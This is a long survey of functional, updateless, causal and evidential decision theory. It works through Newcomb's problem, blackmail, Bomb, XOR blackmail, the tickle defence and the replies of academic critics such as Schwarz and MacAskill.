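The same is true of a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths but are confident that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath means being disposed to do such things, then whether you are one depends on your output, and you should not press. If psychopathy is a separate condition that sometimes overrides your reasoning, the graph resembles the one for Murder Lesion.

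### What FDT kept and what it left out

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares name Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript, Drescher and Dai among FDT's predecessors, along with the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Hofstadter does not appear in their bibliography, although their opening example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins.

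| Theory | What the agent selects | Conditions on what she observes? | How she works out consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act | Yes | Surgery on the node for her output |
| UDT1 | An output for the input she received | No | Mathematical intuition |
| UDT 1.1 | A policy | No | Mathematical intuition |
| FDT as published | An output for the input she received | No | Surgery on the node for her output |
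| FDT as its authors prefer it | A policy | No | Surgery on the node for her output |

The published formula thus combines TDT's surgery with UDT1's treatment of observations. The preferred version is very close to the graph-based theory of 2015, in which the agent already set the node for her algorithm to a whole policy. So the 2017 papers contributed more to the case for the theory than to the theory itself. They put the formula next to those of CDT and EDT, compared the three theories on problems philosophers already discussed, and replied to their arguments for two-boxing.

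They also left out some of what made UDT distinctive. The agent no longer has a list of programs that might be the universe, or preferences about how each of them runs. The puzzles about copies and forgetting that led Dai to UDT are missing, as is counterfactual mugging. An agent who used the published formula would pay Omega, since she would not condition on how the coin landed. But the hitchhiker is a more persuasive example, because an FDT agent who pays the driver can expect to be alive because of it, while one who pays Omega gets nothing.

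Like TDT, FDT lacks a general method for drawing the graph. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a similar method for subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

### Reception in academic philosophy

*Cheating Death in Damascus* came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, with Levinstein as first author, but a philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz, who had refereed it, published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors turned the paper down because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

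Schwarz thought the theory was wrong but did not consider that a reason to reject the paper. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in clarity, in its account of the existing literature and in its arguments. One complaint was that it conflates what would happen if the agent did *A* with what would happen if FDT recommended *A*. These differ in the blackmail case. If FDT recommended refusing, the agent would probably never be blackmailed, and so would never refuse. He advised dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently and asking only what would happen if FDT's output were different.

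This complaint also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT fits a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. According to Schwarz, the theorem requires an agent who supposes that she does *A* to be certain, within that supposition, that she does *A*. But an FDT agent who considers refusing a blackmailer mostly imagines situations in which nobody blackmails her, so she isn't certain within the supposition that she refuses.

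Schwarz also objected that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Mathematicians do this when they assume there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction, but anything follows from such an assumption. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, it would be true that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would contain a million, and equally true that it would be empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture. The comparison helps when an agent is still deliberating, because she does not yet know which of her suppositions is false. But it doesn't determine which other facts she should suppose change along with her output, and FDT's verdicts depend on which ones do.

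Schwarz wondered why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses *A*, which is at least possible. The paper considers a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function changing its forecast to match, which brings back the original problem. Schwarz's version might avoid this when the predictor has examined the agent, since the predictor would have made a different forecast for a different kind of person. It would not help with a twin who reasons as she does but has no causal connection to her, because the twin would stay the same if she were different.

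Schwarz also gave cases in which he thought FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. William MacAskill, another philosopher, did the same in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill wrote that many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong had long taken FDT and its variants very seriously, while academic decision theorists had not. He added that the academics had said little about FDT in public, and cited Schwarz's post as an exception.

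Some later work recognizes FDT as one option among several. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue against EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem is the case that refutes it. They point out that other theories, including FDT, agree with EDT about that problem.

In June 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* compared EDT and CDT with a third theory, PDT, by the average utility their followers would get. It concluded that there is no way to say which theory is best without further assumptions. PDT is optimal among all decision theories if the agents' relevant beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it implies. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar but informal claim for FDT, saying that it appears to do better than CDT and EDT whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome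 depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

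## Does earning more show that a theory is rational?

Hofstadter, Drescher and Yudkowsky each pointed out that people who reason the way he recommends end up with more money. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for functional decision theory (FDT) on the same point. They write that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. They argue that if another theory were correct, a loving parent would have to hide the decision theory textbooks in case she adopted it and did worse.

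### The argument from utility

Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis. In its simplest form, the argument is that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers get a million dollars and two-boxers get a thousand. This is too simple, because someone could reward the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers do well if a predictor pays them and punishes everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every possible problem.

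Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call *fair* problems, much as Yudkowsky had limited his claim for timeless decision theory. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs must be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on how she behaves in that problem, not on which decision theory she follows. They count Newcomb's problem as fair. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

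The argument is stronger for FDT than it was for evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it also gives up smoking for no benefit in the smoking lesion problem. A causal theorist can therefore say that EDT is a bad theory that happens to do well when a predictor rewards irrationality. FDT agents take one box and still smoke, so the causal theorist has to show, rather than assume, that one-boxing is irrational.

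Two papers from the same research community compared the theories on lists of problems. Alex Altair, in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013), concluded that timeless decision theory (TDT) consistently wins where CDT and EDT fail. Daniel Hintze added updateless decision theory (UDT) to the comparison in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). In his terms, one theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some where the other does badly. He argued that TDT dominates CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

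Hintze measured success by expected utility before the agent enters the problem. The timing matters in counterfactual mugging, where a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 before the coin toss and −$100 once the coin has landed tails. A critic who thinks only the second figure should guide the agent can accept all of Hintze's calculations but still reject his ranking.

### The causal theorist's reply

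Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality. Lewis added that two-boxers never had a chance at a million, because the million wasn't in front of them when they chose.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce imagines a conversation between Irene, who took one box and is rich, and Rachel, who took both. Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the thousand, and the predictor knew it too, so she could expect the million not to be there. $1,000 was the most she was going to get. Irene had a million waiting for her and could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Rachel concludes that she got the most available to her and that Irene, though richer, did not.

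Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which irrationality is rewarded without a near-perfect predictor. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family afterwards so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats now have no effect on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit thought that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. If so, a person can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. A defender of FDT can answer that if the robber could read the man accurately, the man would not need the drug. He could refuse to open the safe, and the defender would call that rational.

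In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz says the principle behind two-boxing is that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. But not all two-boxers rely on such a principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the principle of causal dominance and instead defend two-boxing by arguing from a link between rational choice, guidance and getting the most actual value.

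*Two-boxing is irrational* asks what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she expects $1,000. She can't say that her aim is to get the most money, because she believes she will get more if she takes one box. She can only say that she wants more than she *would* get if she took one box. The paper argues that such a comparison justifies an act only if it leads to some plain aim that the act achieves. For example, a businessman might want to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he thinks the rival would have made a million, he has the plain aim of making more than a million. The two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty, so her comparison gives her only the aim of getting more than nothing, which she also expects to achieve by taking one box.

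She can reject this requirement, since she thinks choosing well just means getting more than she otherwise would. But the argument shows that she has to defend this as a goal in its own right.

### What makes a problem fair?

Schwarz objected in *On Functional Decision Theory* that "fair" has no neutral meaning. If a fair problem is one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, we need to know what kind of dependence is meant. A causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair because its outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz saw a way to define "fair" so that FDT agents do best in many fair problems, but thought that definition was tailored to FDT.

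Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win, even though each agent's payoff depends only on what it does. Intuitively, one should compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result when the punisher has a copy of the CDT agent instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to find the matching problem for a different agent.

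In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz later devised a problem he called Newcomb's Revenge. There are again two boxes, and the transparent one holds $1,000. A demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's *original* problem. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. But someone who would take one box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, and someone who would take both leaves with $1,001,000.

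Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference between it and Newcomb's original problem, since the demon rewards a disposition in both. Defenders of FDT disagree because they think an agent can get the million in the original problem by taking one box, whereas nothing she does in Newcomb's Revenge will help. A causal theorist denies that her choice can get her the million in either problem, so the two sides won't agree on what is fair until they settle their dispute over the original problem.

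Which disposition earns more depends on how common each problem is. If predictions are perfect and an agent faces one of the two problems, a disposition to one-box earns more on average when the original problem is more than about 50.03% likely. A reader told Schwarz that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also notes that opponents in game theory commonly model each other.

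Schwarz replied that real people care about more than money, including one another, their integrity and their reputation. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is the dominant act and CDT recommends it. If a blackmail victim is too proud to give in, CDT recommends refusing. Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent the right concerns. On his view, the success of cooperative people is not evidence for FDT over CDT.

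Schwarz was less sure about a case that came out of a discussion with another reader. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, and all reason from the same data. Small malfunctions are possible but very unlikely. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would be a sign of a fault and a reason to land early. So CDT seems to tell each pilot to vote for landing early, which would divert every flight. Schwarz found this perplexing and admitted that it looks like a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

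### Blackmail

In Schwarz's best-known counterexample, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation, so you have no reason to build a reputation for refusing.

FDT recommends refusing, because if your decision procedure led you to refuse, she would probably not have blackmailed you. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

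One defender correctly objected that FDT would tell you to pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she blackmails everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing only if she wrongly blackmails fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. But Schwarz's counterexample needs only one possible blackmailer that reliable, so it stands, although very few people who would refuse would ever face it.

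Yudkowsky and Soares's version, with a demand of $1,000, damage of $1,000,000 and an error rate of 0.09%, shows how each side can claim to do better. Suppose 10,000 FDT agents, who refuse, and 10,000 CDT agents, who pay, face the blackmailer:

| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive a letter | 9 | 10,000 |
| Average loss among all 10,000 | $900 | $1,000 |
| Average loss among those with a letter | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

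Neither side disputes these figures. FDT agents do better if we count everyone, but CDT agents do far better if we compare only agents who face the same choice. Schwarz prefers the second comparison because he thinks a decision theory should give good results in a situation no matter how that situation came about. He agrees that the first comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But even then, he says, which theory does better depends on the environment, since the agent might live among people who punish followers of FDT.

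Another defender argued that you can't tell whether you are the real victim or the hypothetical one in the blackmailer's prediction, and that if you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument is more plausible if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of you than if she is just a good judge of character.

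### Procreation

In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make your life miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he might well have had none, and you would not exist. Under FDT, you should therefore have a child. A CDT agent in your position remains childless and is happier.

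Suppose a miserable life is worth 60 to you and a childless one 100. Let *q* be the probability that you would not exist if FDT's output were "don't procreate". Procreating is worth 60, and not procreating is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so FDT recommends procreating if *q* is above 40%. You know that you exist, but you don't use this knowledge when you compare the two outputs.

Defenders reply that the father can't have faced the same choice. The son has a reason to procreate only because his own existence depends on the same decision, so the father would need a similar reason involving *his* father, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor would have had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz points out that he stipulated only that the son has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice. This saves the case from contradiction. But if the belief is false,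 the case falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which covers only agents with accurate beliefs.

Another reader complained that the comparison is unequal, because the CDT agent can choose a happy life, while the FDT agent's only alternative to misery is not existing. That is how the FDT agent sees the choice. Schwarz would say that both agents already exist and have the same options, and that the FDT agent does worse because she misdescribes those options.

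### Bomb

MacAskill's counterexample in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has much higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn you slowly to death if you take it. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100.

You must choose between two boxes, Left and Right. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice, and she put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right, so there is a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

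FDT recommends taking Left. If that were your procedure's output, the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would almost certainly be empty, and you would save $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation here violates a basic principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will give you, you should take the act with the highest payoff. He considers the recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of FDT's rivals.

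FDT's recommendation depends on how bad it is to burn to death. With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, a policy of taking Left is better as long as burning is less bad than losing $10²⁶. If the predictor erred once in a million times, the limit would be $100 million, and many people would pay for the Right box under FDT too.

Demski answered that Left is the best choice given the probabilities that define the problem, because someone who would take Left will almost never find a bomb there. Demski thinks that whoever poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents end up in it, and should judge them by how they do across all the possible outcomes of that process. By this standard, someone who finds the bomb is like a gambler who accepted an excellent bet and lost.

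A critic can reply that the gambler has already placed the bet, while the person with the note has not taken a box and can still walk away alive for $100. Demski's answer gives a clear standard by which taking Left is best, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a person about to choose should use everything she knows.

A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that the original description doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, so an accurate predictor puts no bomb there. The bomb in front of you is then the result of an error unrelated to how you respond to bombs, and under UDT you should take Right. The conflict arises only if the simulation also sees a bomb. A July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, removes the ambiguity by stating that Omega predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb.

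In that version, you might be the simulation. A selfish person could reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, and that taking Left kills her if she is real, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, so some of the resistance to taking Left may come from values that the theory leaves out.

Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent is already safe in the city and paying can only cost her money. Anyone who approves of paying for reasons beyond keeping one's word has already given up the principle. For them, the question in Bomb is how much an agent should be willing to sacrifice. Defenders of FDT were still responding to the case in 2025, when *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* attributed many of the objections to misunderstanding.

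### Are the two sides answering the same question?

MacAskill suspected that FDT and CDT answer different questions. He distinguished a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act was right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb such as not bringing your queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime. If so, FDT is not competing with CDT.

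He also doubted that FDT is the best procedure. Which procedure is best depends on the world, and if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything else. Nobody could do the calculations for FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules.

MacAskill's alternative is to apply CDT to everything, including acts, rules and characters. He could then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but that it is right to be a person who cooperates. The second claim depends on being a cooperator having good effects, as it might if other people can tell what sort of person you are. CDT gives you no reason to become a cooperator if the prediction was made before you could influence it.

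Demski thought that "UDT gets the most utility" has a definite meaning, namely that it gets the highest expected utility as judged from its own prior. MacAskill replied that this can't be the right measure. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both and learned that you prefer hummus. He argued that, judged from your prior, you should order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy from the prior is to order whichever sandwich you find you like, so UDT recommends hummus too. Demski is right, because here, unlike in Bomb, nothing else depends on how you would respond to the evidence.

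In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the view that the two sides are answering different questions. He distinguishes advising an agent already in a situation from designing an agent to put into it. A designer should be able to put any decision procedure into a problem, run it, and average the results. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes meets this condition, and one-boxers get more on average. The smoking lesion problem doesn't, because a CDT agent who knows that people like her smoke whether or not they have the lesion can't believe the usual statistics apply to her.

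Lewis held that decision theory should also advise people who are not fully rational, especially in how they think about themselves. Demski thinks a designer has no reason to build such flaws into an agent. But he admits that a UDT agent needs a prior, which the problem does not supply, whereas CDT and EDT agents can use their current beliefs.

He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice about one decision should not defeat the purpose of the others. An agent who would take the extra $1,000 if she saw a full box makes it very unlikely that she will ever see one.

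MacAskill's distinction explains part of the disagreement. A causal theorist can agree that it would be better to be a one-boxer, and a defender of FDT can agree that taking Left kills the person with the note. But that person still has to take one of the boxes, and the theories disagree about which one. She should take Left according to FDT and Right according to CDT.

### What philosophers think

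David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in their PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21% towards taking one, while the rest gave other answers, such as not knowing the problem well enough. In 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% one. Among the small group of decision theory specialists in the 2009 survey, the figures were 61% and 26%. This fits with *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which describes CDT as the dominant theory among people who work in the field.

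The surveys show that most specialists knew the argument from utility and found it unconvincing. They don't measure support for FDT, because a one-boxer may follow EDT instead.

### What could settle the dispute

Experiments with real predictors could not settle this question, because both sides already expect one-boxers to leave with more money. Evidence about how often people face problems like Newcomb's or Newcomb's Revenge would help someone decide what kind of agent to build or become, but it would not show whether a person already facing the two boxes should take one or both.

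A neutral definition of fairness would help more. Demski thinks one-player games drawn as decision trees are a good place to start, because no predictor can punish an agent for her theory in them. UDT is optimal in such games if we score a whole plan from the start of the tree. A causal theorist would not accept this scoring, because she would rather judge each choice from the point where the agent makes it.

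Each side could also show that the other's principle fails in cases that the principle's supporters care about. The random coin in Death in Damascus is a problem of this kind for CDT, and Bomb is one for FDT. Neither case has settled the matter, because Schwarz defends CDT's refusal to buy the coin and Demski defends FDT's choice of the Left box.

Lewis thought the two sides relied on different conditionals. One-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Irene and Rachel agree about how much money each received, but they disagree about how much Rachel would have received if she had taken one box, and they can't work that out from their winnings.

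## Conditional probability or intervention?

The theories in this family also differ over which of Lewis's two kinds of conditional to use. Drescher thought of his theory as a modified form of evidential decision theory (EDT). In 2009 Dai called his own formulation an "evidential" version of timeless decision theory (TDT) and Yudkowsky's a "causal" one, and asked what advantage the causal version had. Functional decision theory (FDT) kept the causal version. In both versions, the agent chooses an output of her algorithm rather than a physical act. The versions differ over how she should suppose that the algorithm gives a particular output.

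### Two formulas

Write A(x) for the output of the agent's algorithm on observation x, and V for the utility she ends up with. She picks the act *a* that maximises one of these:

- Conditioning: E(V | A(x) = *a*)
- Surgery: E(V | do(A(x) = *a*))

Under the first formula, she asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs *a*. Everything she believes is correlated with that output changes, whatever the reason for the correlation. Under the second formula, only the things downstream of that output in her graph change.

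Dai would assume, as a provisional axiom, that the algorithm is equivalent to some mapping from inputs to outputs, and then recompute all the probabilities. He thought this simpler because it needs no graph. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a formula like the first one in a footnote and call it "an evidential version of FDT". They ask for a graph instead because all but one of the agent's suppositions about her output are false mathematical statements, and nobody has defined probabilities conditional on those.

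They also give an example in which ordinary EDT goes wrong because it conditions on acts. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. She reasons that if she took the $100, a ray must have struck her, and she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about what she would do.

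This example counts against conditioning on the act, but not on the output of her algorithm. The ray changes what her body does without changing that output. If she conditions on the output being "take $100", she has no reason to expect a trip to the hospital, so she takes the $100.

### XOR blackmail

A harder problem for EDT is XOR blackmail, named after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $10,000. A perfect predictor who never lies finds out whether the house has termites and whether the owner would send $100 after receiving a particular letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these is true. The letter explains this arrangement and asks for the $100.

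| Owner's policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $10,000 | Letter, loses $100 | $199 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $10,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100 |

Suppose the letter arrives and the owner follows EDT. If she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $100. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $10,000. So she pays, and she would pay any demand below $10,000.

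An FDT agent sets the node for her response to the letter, without conditioning on the letter's arrival. Her expected loss is $199 if she pays and $100 if she refuses, so she refuses. An EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter came would also refuse. Her policy would then be no evidence about termites, so she would give them a 1% chance under either policy and calculate the same two losses.

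The problem comes from conditioning on the letter. Whether the house has termites and whether the owner would pay are independent, but the letter's arrival depends on both. Once she knows it has arrived, she could infer either fact from the other, so her paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) also refuses, because paying does not remove termites. But she would say that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent whose house has termites would say that if she had paid, no letter would have come.

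In the original version of the problem, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an AI trader faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks for $100 million. On average, a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million and a policy of paying costs $100.2 million. Yudkowsky calls the problem the *termite dilemma* and objects to the word "blackmail" because the predictor did not put the termites there and makes no threat.

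Suppose 10,000 owners would pay if they received the letter and 10,000 would refuse. About 100 houses in each group have termites, but the owners who would pay also send the predictor a total of $990,000. They lose more as a group, even though, as a defender of EDT can point out, those who pay lose far less among people who receive the letter.

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case without such an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. The light is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light certain to be red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

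John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he has a 90% chance of being tortured. The light is weaker evidence of torture if he is someone who pays, because he may have rigged it himself. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that a payer's chance of torture is about 87% in a variant where one flash is bright and the other dim, so that no two of his experiences are alike. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays, even though payers are tortured just as often as everyone else.

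He should keep his money according to both FDT and CDT. Conditioning on a policy before he sees any light leads to the same choice, because the chance of torture is then 50% under every policy.

### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion problem, EDT seems to imply that the agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a self-aware EDT agent would smoke. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices the craving, or "tickle", already has whatever evidence her desires provide about the lesion, and acting on them gives her no more.

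Suppose she notices her craving and becomes 90% sure that she has the lesion. With the usual figures, her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, whether she smokes or not, so she smokes and gains the $1,000.

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. He thought the forecast and the act both come from the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so she takes both boxes. The defence answers the smoking lesion objection to EDT, but it also means that EDT no longer recommends one-boxing, the answer that attracted many people to the theory.

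Eells's argument is less convincing for a predictor than for a lesion. An agent can know all her beliefs and desires before she has worked out what they will lead her to choose. If the predictor has already worked it out, her choice is still evidence about the forecast. TDT relies on this difference. The agent conditions on her own starting state, which deals with the lesion in the way Eells proposed, but she does not yet know the output of her computation, which still bears on the forecast. In 2009, someone replying to Dai cited this ability to screen off earlier causes as an advantage of the causal version.

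The defence does not help EDT in XOR blackmail, because the letter connects termites with the agent's actual choice, not with a craving she could notice beforehand. She pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Richard Jeffrey's proposal, that an agent should choose only an act she would still prefer after deciding on it, does not help either. An owner who already knows that she will pay still prefers paying. Isaacs and Levinstein think a requirement like Jeffrey's probably would change EDT's advice to John, but they object that such requirements sometimes rule out every available act.

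A recent proposal by Simon Huttegger for reconciling EDT with CDT along these lines has the agent revise her beliefs as she deliberates. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) extends it to problems where her preference keeps reversing.

### Spohn's route to one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until he came to think that the causal theorist's usual excuse was "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal theorist should take one box. His argument depends on distinguishing the act from the decision that causes it.

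He introduces it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and you get the money whether or not you go on to drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, since the scan will already be over. But if you realize this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

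On the ordinary causal graph, drinking leads only to feeling ill. Spohn adds a node for the decision, which you make before midnight and then do not reconsider. The node has arrows to the scanner's reading and to the drinking. Deciding to drink causes both the $10,000 and a few bad hours, which together are better than neither, so you should decide to drink. At noon you carry out the decision.

Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem. In it, your decision causes both your act and the forecast, so you should decide to take one box. If you then delete the decision node, an arrow from the act back to the forecast replaces this common cause. Spohn explains the apparent backward causation as a result of leaving an ordinary cause, the decision, out of the smaller graph.

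Eells had also put the decision into the graph. In his version, some earlier, unknown factor influences both the decision and the forecast, and an agent who is aware of her own decision takes both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with two imaginary cases. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, you may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, you should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second case. He also thinks he remains a causal theorist, because every arrow in the full graph stands for ordinary causation.

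The obvious objection is that people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide only when they are standing in front of the boxes, after the forecast. Spohn answered that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa, though you may never have thought about it. He admitted that this might be the weak part of his account.

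Spohn also differs from FDT here. A predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born could not have observed any commitment of hers, whereas FDT requires only that the predictor worked out what her algorithm outputs. Two separated twins raise a similar difficulty, since neither one's decision causes the other's. Spohn addressed that problem separately in "Dependency Equilibria" (2007). *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* notes that this paper was meant to justify cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph, which brings it closer to Yudkowsky's approach.

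### Does one-boxing cause the million?

Some philosophers doubt that conditioning and intervention conflict in Newcomb's problem. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, start from an example of Michael Dummett's in which he finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He can find no ordinary explanation, but he thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!" Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem.

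Price and Liu then ask the causal theorist what she means by "cause". If she has an independent test, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational choice must always respect it. If she says instead that A causes B when it is rational to do A for the sake of B, she cannot use causation to show that paying for "Click!" is irrational, because the two sides disagree about whether it is rational. Price and Liu prefer the second answer, which would allow CDT to recommend one box.

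Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, agrees with one-boxers only in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem. In more realistic cases he sides with the causal theorists and thinks evidential theorists should too.

### What would separate the two versions?

Both 2017 papers officially define FDT using surgery, though Yudkowsky and Soares say that some functional decision theorists do not fully endorse their equations and some hope for a definition based on conditioning. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe FDT as CDT with a different view of what the agent influences. Dai's version remains the main example of conditioning on an algorithm's output. Outside this family of theories, Arif Ahmed defends EDT itself, and Spohn reaches one-boxing using only causal arrows.

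In 2009 a reply to Dai suggested that the difference might disappear if the agent does not update on what she observes. It does disappear in every problem above where the two versions can be compared. The versions would differ only in a case where something is correlated with the agent's output but does not depend on it, and where that correlation remains when she does not update on her observations.

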